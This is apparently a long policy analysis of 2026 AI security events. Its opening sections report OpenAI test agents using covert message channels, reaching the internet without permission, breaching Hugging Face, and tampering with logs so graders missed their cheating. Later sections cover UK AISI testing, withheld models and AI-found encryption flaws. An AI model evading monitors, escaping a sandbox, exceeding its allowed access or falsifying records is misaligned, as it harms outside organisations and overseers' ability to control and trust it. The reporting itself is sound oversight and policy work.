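Somebody at OpenAI therefore had relevant evidence for about 46 days before the breach began.

In late May, the team saw an agent, a model working on a task by itself, exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI had not meant agents to use. It also saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whom the team told, if anyone. WIRED asked why staff who knew had apparently not alerted the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson did not answer the question and repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

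According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the team decided not to pass the information up the chain. OpenAI's report records only what the team observed, so the team may have told a manager who let the matter drop. In that case, the manager failed to pass the information on, and a rule telling staff to report such sightings would not have prevented this.

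On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to a test of hacking skills and found that the agents were using the same kind of message channel that another group had seen a month before. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. This looks like uncertainty absorption on a small scale, because the people running the test needed only the conclusion, while the observation behind it did not reach the leaders who could have used it eight days later.

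Those leaders became involved after the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail late on 4 July. The security team opened an incident the next day, took the service offline and began repairs. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the affected software to its maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message channel or its significance. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the working theory that day was "wildly different" from what he knew later. The leaders acted quickly on the damage they could see. The fault was that colleagues in two other groups had seen behaviour that might have helped explain the damage and did not pass this on.

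The report to the software's maker went out within a day, perhaps because security staff know what to do with a flaw in someone else's product. It is less obvious where staff should report an odd observation about a model. OpenAI already had an AI safety incident plan, but it has since promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

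Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Its disclosure of 16 July described an autonomous system of AI agents, but Hugging Face could not identify who was running it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked whether the agents might be theirs, though the company had been running hacking tests with agents all week and had closed off an internal breach less than two weeks before. The people making the inquiry may not have known about the tests or the breach.

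A separate alert on 19 July, about activity inside OpenAI's own network, led to the connection. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The published chronology does not establish when Hugging Face found that name, but if it had done so by 17 July, a fuller conversation that day might have revealed the connection three days sooner.

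Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the time from the intrusion to the explanation at roughly ten days, though OpenAI's dates make it nine. Most of the delay occurred because OpenAI had not yet made the connection. It told Hugging Face on the day it did, and told the public the day after.

### What the first public statement omitted

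In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity in its own network, but a hurried reader could have thought that OpenAI had discovered the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on its new controls. The statement did not mention the warnings of May and June, and it is unclear when the committee heard about them.

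OpenAI staff described some of the agents' earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, 36 days after the company first admitted its role, the technical report disclosed that employees had noticed this activity when it happened.

The report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post published that day said they "should have", which concedes that the company fell short. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Forlini and WIRED all quoted the "could have" wording. TNW's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, went further than either document. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, and neither document said that it would have.

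TNW also wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models in testing were reaching the open internet. One team knew, and treating its knowledge as the company's hides the most important failure here, the gap between what that team knew and what the rest of the company knew. A court or regulator might still have good reasons to treat the team's knowledge as the company's.

### Why California received no incident report

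Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, three clearly did not occur:

- The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Nobody died or suffered an injury, so it would not have mattered even if the weights had been involved.
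- The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.
- The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the words, but again nobody was hurt.

The fourth kind, deception, is much harder to dismiss. It does not require an injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena examined the question in July and could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had merely used every available means of solving the task.

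The August reports supplied evidence on that point. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader would not notice their cheating. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini about "a large project to tamper with the logs" of the agents' own actions. But OpenAI found little sign that models tried to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of a model's actions changed what its graders or monitors received. The deception is harder to deny now than it was in July, though a lawyer could argue that tricking a developer's grader is different from deceiving the developer.

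The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Arnold and Llerena thought this requirement was arguably met. Two news reports described the exclusion as broader than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

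Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited harm is far less serious than mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI's later description of the event gives some support for finding such a risk, since the company called it a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Whether that possibility amounts to a materially increased risk of harm on the scale the law requires is a matter of judgement.

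Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but less obvious than the absence of injuries makes it seem. He also stated it 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the best evidence of deception. The office later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant the law to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That explains the law's purpose but does not address the fourth kind of incident.

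Even a broader reporting duty might not have produced a report before the breach. If the 27 June alert had started California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the breach began. A limit that started with the late-May sighting would have expired around 10 June, about a month before the breach, but it would have helped only if the team had told whoever files such reports.

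OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the intrusion, according to a statement it gave Bloomberg, which KQED reported. The company later asked for a stronger California law. State attorneys general may learn more than the emergency office did. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena. Investigators with those powers could ask for any messages the May team sent.

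### A report to Brussels, and others in doubt

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the European Commission's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article doesn't give the date of the report. The EU Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline was 25 July if OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July.

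In September, independent security researchers reported a second incident, writing that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. But if the agents did no harm, even a broad interpretation might not require a report.

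Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which agents took over a dormant German-language website and used it to exchange messages. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as saying that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. He declined to say when. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Its article links to an earlier piece whose URL contains "not just a tick-box", a phrase that also appears in TNW's quote from Regnier, so the two outlets may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same remarks. It would be unwise to rely on either version without seeing the filing.

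### Whether the EU Act covers an escape from a test

The case against coverage is that the main model had not been released. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a European policy think tank, relies on the Act's exemption for testing before release and points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI ran this evaluation internally, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

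But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. This is the best argument for applying the Act, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI had limited Sol to approved customers in late June, so it matters exactly when the model reached the European market. For the Act to apply, the intrusion must also have caused a kind of harm that the Act lists, and stolen credentials and copied code do not clearly fit any of them.

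Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Act covered this intrusion but may not cover the next, and Sol's involvement makes that plausible. If the research prototype had done the same damage alone, the argument based on Sol would not apply, but Hugging Face would have been no better off. OpenAI's decision to file a report does not settle the dispute, because a careful company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

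The Commission acted before lawyers agreed. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that its officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office acquired its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of the most powerful models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

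In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent the companies requests. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name any company.

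Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a request for information is the first of three powers the AI Office can use in sequence. A request does not mean that the office has found a violation, but a company that ignores it or gives misleading answers can face a fine. The office could therefore obtain the internal record that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. The topics Virkkunen listed do not show whether the office has asked who knew about the agents in May or why the tests resumed on 7 July.

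### Hindsight and the harmless alerts

The warnings look clearer in hindsight. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack and had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the on-call staff had reason to expect suspicious activity. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts they handled that spring and summer, or how many proved harmless, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff ignored a rare signal or made the same reasonable decision that had worked many times before.

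Suppose that one test run in 1,000 involves a real escape, and that a monitoring system flags 95% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 real escapes and 999 harmless runs. Only about 9% of the flagged runs would be real escapes, so staff who let every flagged run continue would be right more than nine times in ten.

They could still be making the wrong decision. If a pause would prevent the escape, pausing at every alert is worthwhile whenever an escape would do more than about 12 times as much harm as a pause. A break-in at another company probably does far more harm than that. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not justify continuing, unless pauses are very disruptive or so frequent that staff stop taking alerts seriously.

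OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and the post containing it gives no false alarm rate. cep argues that any oversight based on models' reasoning must first deal with this problem, and that nobody has done so.

The number of real escapes is also uncertain. On 28 July OpenAI said its review had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. Outside researchers later exposed the incidents involving RubyGems and the German website, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models. A company that counts only the escapes it has noticed will underestimate how often an alert is real.

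Even in hindsight, some of these decisions are easier to defend than others. The on-call staff on 27 June had to weigh the disruption of stopping a test against a danger that nobody had yet seen. The late-May team could have told the security leaders what it saw without stopping anything. The restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend, because the security team had by then found a serious compromise of an internal system, and waiting another week would have done little harm beyond delaying research. Stuckey's remark suggests that the leaders misunderstood the cause. If so, their decision is more understandable, but the failure to pass on the information from May did more damage.

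Stopping the test on 27 June might only have postponed the breach. After the July repairs, the agents got back onto the internet in about a day, so OpenAI probably had to change the test conditions, which would have required understanding the agents' behaviour first.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe automated alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff continued the test because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue, but only if the system had classed that alert as one of the most severe. The rule would not have covered the late-May sighting if a person, rather than a monitoring system, had raised the concern.

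## Britain's AI Security Institute, its ministers and the American request to go first, 2026

OpenAI's security leaders missed the warnings of May and June because other groups in the company had them. A government that depends on developers' reports can miss a finding in the same way, so the British government employs its own testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their first-hand findings pass through only a few people before reaching the prime minister. But neither AISI nor the ministers it advises can block a release, and AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer, usually an American company, chooses to provide it.

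### How results reach ministers

AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. In September 2025 Anthropic said government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Early access gives a developer time to fix problems before launch.

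AISI publishes many of its results, including some that are awkward for developers. In the summer of 2026 it described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes. It is less clear how much say developers have over the text. In its account of its Mythos Preview test, AISI does not disclose whether Anthropic reviewed the account or had to consent to publication. METR is more open about this. In its summary of a Mythos 5.1 test, METR (2026) stated that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off the final version. A similar note from AISI would let readers judge whether a company could have softened a result.

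Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, led by Liz Kendall. Kanishka Narayan, a more junior minister, handled matters relating to it, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Andy Burnham then became prime minister and abolished the department on his first day. Kendall left the government, while Narayan kept the AI job and now attends cabinet, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

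AISI also has a more personal link to the prime minister's office through Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer while advising Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, on AI. In September Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the prime minister's office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A test result can therefore reach Downing Street through someone who understands it, but because Leung holds both posts, the taskforce's security adviser is not an independent check on AISI's conclusions.

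The reorganisation also moved cyber security policy to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to SC Magazine UK, so a finding about hacking now has to pass between departments to reach the officials who write that policy. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake and warned that spreading the work over three departments would make coordination harder.

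Parliament has found AISI harder to reach. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director in September that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The committee wanted evidence on AI and the workforce, so the delay may be a poor guide to how AISI would treat an urgent question about a hazard.

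### The Mythos Preview test

The AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April. Ministers were citing the test by 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model.

Some of the tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

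These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation that includes industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the machinery.

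The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, they lacked the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because it had not tested the model on any.

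Ten attempts are also very few, so three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions succeeded 45% of the time, their results would still differ by three or more about one time in four. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no model had done so before.

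### What ministers did with the result

The government has not published the briefing that ministers received on this test, so their letters and speeches are the best evidence of what they were told. On 15 April Kendall and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). They fairly reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, but they gave no success rates and did not mention that the simulated networks had no defenders.

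The omission probably did little harm. Kendall and Jarvis asked firms to discuss cyber security at board level, keep to basic protections and sign up for official warnings. AISI had recommended much the same basics, and the firms that most needed the advice were the weakly defended ones the test had shown to be at risk. A minister deciding whether to disconnect a power station's control systems would have needed the omitted details much more.

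Jarvis mentioned the test again a week later, in the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). Kendall met with large companies. The Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event, according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Kendall also told reporters that other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

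Ministers had little need for a power to block the release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already restricted the model. The lack of that power mattered more with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 30 April, AISI had tested GPT-5.5 and judged it comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026) pointed out that it was on general sale. If ministers had wanted to stop the sale, they could only have asked OpenAI to do so.

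Ministers can spend money and propose laws, but both take longer than a product launch. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team that responds to incidents involving AI agents. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In 2026 Ritchie was still urging Burnham to deliver them, and in October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

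### From 4.7 months to four, and then five

One number in the April letter changed as ministers repeated it. In February AISI had estimated how quickly the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete was growing, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. It published the estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ministers used a version of the number in the April letter, in Kendall's June speech (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*) and in Narayan's September statement.

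| Who, and when in 2026 | Doubling time | What was doubling |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, February estimate | 4.7 months | Length of hacking tasks that models could complete, in a narrow set of tests |
| Kendall and Jarvis, April | 4 months | "Frontier model capabilities" |
| Kendall, June | 4 months | "Some model capabilities" |
| Narayan, September | 5 months | Length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete |

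The April version is the least accurate. It presented a measure of one skill as a statement about AI in general, and it rounded 4.7 months down to four instead of up to five. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows about sixfold in a year, compared with eightfold at four months and not quite threefold at eight months, AISI's previous estimate. The estimate also depended on conditions that none of the ministers mentioned. AISI counted a task only if models succeeded 80% of the time, and it limited how much text they could process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

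Kendall and Jarvis may have had a reason for using four months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted, and AISI could have given ministers a newer estimate privately. But AISI wrote in May that it was unclear whether these models marked a new, faster trend. Business leaders could not have checked the figure in April, because AISI had not yet published the estimate behind it.

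Narayan's statement restored most of the detail missing from the letter. It named the skill, used the better rounding and added that most recent models had exceeded the trend. But it came almost five months after the letter, and far fewer business leaders are likely to have read it.

A caveat survived much better in November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by AISI's directors on 29 November, discussed AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The next day Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' headline, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), kept "could" but dropped the uncertainty, though the article quoted the whole sentence.

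Burnham probably kept the doubt because the directors had put it in the middle of their main sentence, where he would have had to cut it deliberately. His office also published the four-page letter that day (Prime Minister's Office, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), so anyone could compare his words with the original.

### The models AISI did not receive

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was a first for a major model and that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. METR, for instance, had the model for ten business days, though to examine automated research rather than hacking. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted twin,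 Fable 5.1, as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, which made Mythos 5.1 especially relevant to AISI's work on hacking.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

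The evidence that AISI lacked access is clearest for Mythos 5.1, because its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed withholding its models. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to the Cabinet Office.

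The official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and "they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The Astra test fits that policy if American agencies had finished with the model first.

Anthropic did not explain why it had withheld Mythos 5.1. It announced that only certain American organisations had access to the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. This suggests the government's wishes played a part, but does not prove it. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

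The British government avoided voicing criticism in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and that "these risks do not stop at national borders". The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American companies were becoming protectionist. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the withheld model in the Commons. In the quoted reply, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help to keep people safe, but he did not address the withheld model.

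On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. When the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the story, representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to requests for comment. If the report is right, the companies are free to share models with AISI again but are not obliged to.

### The case for letting the United States go first

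A model that can find unknown flaws in common software can also find them in American government networks, so it is reasonable for American agencies to want time to look for those flaws before more people have the model. As with Project Glasswing, each additional holder also increases the risk of theft or accident.

AISI's own record gives this argument some support. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had reported an incident of its own, one of several that summer in which agents being tested did things their operators had not intended. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and began to tighten its controls. The Next Web described what appears to be the same episode as AISI's testers catching OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving, an account that makes AISI look better than the minister's does.

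But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also escaped from tests that the companies were running or had commissioned, so keeping a model in American hands does not keep it contained. British and American agencies also use much of the same software, so both countries could benefit if AISI found a flaw. The security argument justifies a short American head start under agreed safeguards, but not keeping AISI out until after a release, when customers already have the model. Washington has influence over the companies because they are American, but that does not explain how delaying a British test makes anyone safer.

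CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not published its framework for testing models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot judge how long a reasonable head start would be.

### What an ally loses by waiting

The most obvious loss is time. Suppose AISI had been unable to start testing Mythos Preview until 7 May, 30 days after Anthropic announced it. GPT-5.5, which had comparable skill, was already on general sale by 30 April. Kendall and Jarvis would have been warning companies about an ability that criminals could already buy, though GPT-5.5's own safeguards might have stopped some of them. A wait can also last months, as it did for the European Union's cyber security agency. After months of talks, it began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

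A late test also leaves AISI no time to help developers strengthen a model's safeguards before release, which is part of its job. AISI can still report a weakness after release, but customers, and perhaps attackers, may find it first.

Waiting also leaves ministers without an independent account. They could still read the developer's system card or hear what American agencies had concluded, but AISI could not check either against its own results. If AISI keeps missing the strongest models, its trend estimates will also understate the pace of progress. AISI shares what it learns about testing with partners such as Australia, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, so the gap would affect other countries too.

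AISI could still use Fable 5.1 in September, as any customer could. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. But those safeguards are meant to block risky hacking requests, which are the requests AISI most needs to make.

### AISI and CAISI

AISI appears to be larger than CAISI, its American counterpart. Narayan puts AISI's technical staff at "over a hundred", and the Cabinet Office calls it the best-funded security institute in the world. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that it has more overall capacity than CAISI. He also called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". None of the three gives a staff count for CAISI, and the Cabinet Office has an interest in praising its own institute.

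AISI also seems closer to its head of government than CAISI is. AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on a Sunday, and he quoted them to Parliament on Monday. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the request to keep models from AISI came from a White House office. This suggests White House staff, rather than CAISI, decided who should test first.

Neither institute is independent of its government, and both governments want their AI industries to grow. The taskforce that Leung advises has to find ways for AI to increase British prosperity as well as advise on security. Outsiders have some protection against this conflict of interest because they can compare a minister's statements with AISI's published test results.

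CAISI's advantage is that it has US government power behind it. The Commerce Department's June ban on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend two models, and a developer that refuses AISI faces nothing comparable. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". The reported reversal in October makes that forecast look too firm, but it also shows that a decision in Washington can change AISI's access.

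Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute which depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it might not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations.

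## Weaknesses in encryption, reported privately for months, 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies had reported the weaknesses to officials privately, and neither side would name the affected methods. Britain's AISI publishes many of its test results, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers say, but they had no such results to compare with the US announcement. Four months earlier, Anthropic had published two discoveries of the same kind in enough detail for other cryptographers to check them.

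### The attacks Anthropic published in July

The software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in the spring were programming mistakes, which a maintainer can correct in an update. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic methods. Such a flaw affects every program that uses the method, however well the program is written, and the usual remedy is to replace the method.

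One attack was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could forge most of the signatures in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing "post-quantum" replacements that would resist it. HAWK was a candidate and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In 60 hours, Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halves the effective length of a key. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to find the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer.

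Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could restore the lost strength by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The version of AES that Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only with three of them removed. Cryptographers often study shortened ciphers to learn how much safety margin the full ones have. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages with the same key. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

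Outside cryptographers could check the HAWK result by running the attack code Anthropic released and seeing whether it recovered a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so specialists have to check the argument step by step. The model found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. Anthropic published the full paper and the model's written reasoning from the session in which it had the main idea.

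Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, at least four weeks before publication, and shared advance copies with the US government and companies. It told NIST's public mailing list on the day of release. Everyone who could repair or reject HAWK therefore had the original evidence. The post also raised the harder case of a model finding a flaw that immediately affects real systems, and suggested that academia, government and industry should work out together how to respond.

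### From private reports to a public warning

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" these to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. As with Mythos Preview, no American incident-reporting deadline applied. The companies also said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were.

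Most of the remaining details come from unnamed sources. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 2026), VandeHei wrote that private talks had been going on since the summer. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause, and it was unclear whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cited two sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request.

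| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic gives the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers | Anthropic |
| Summer onwards | Developers and officials hold private talks about progress on breaking encryption | Press report without named sources |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes the HAWK and AES attacks | Public record |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source |
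| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a near standstill | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused too | Press report |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other agencies disclose that AI companies have found weaknesses | Public record |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Press report |
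| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Public record |
| 8 December | The NSA disputes the reports about a pause | Press report of the agency's response |

It is unclear when officials first learned of the unpublished weaknesses. Some of the summer's conversations may have been about the HAWK and AES results, which Anthropic shared with the government shortly before publishing them. If officials learned of the unpublished weaknesses during the summer, the public warning came between ten weeks and five and a half months later.

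The NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could truthfully deny slowing AI even if it had asked companies to stop one narrow line of research, but denying any such request would directly contradict the sources.

The companies have neither confirmed nor denied a pause publicly, and their joint statement doesn't mention one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming one on a podcast broadcast on 6 December, when he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it. He would have had little reason to defend that authority if the government had never tried to use it. Several news organisations have reported the pauses, though they may have relied on some of the same people. The evidence that some research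 stopped is therefore fairly strong, but the NSA's exact role in stopping it is disputed.

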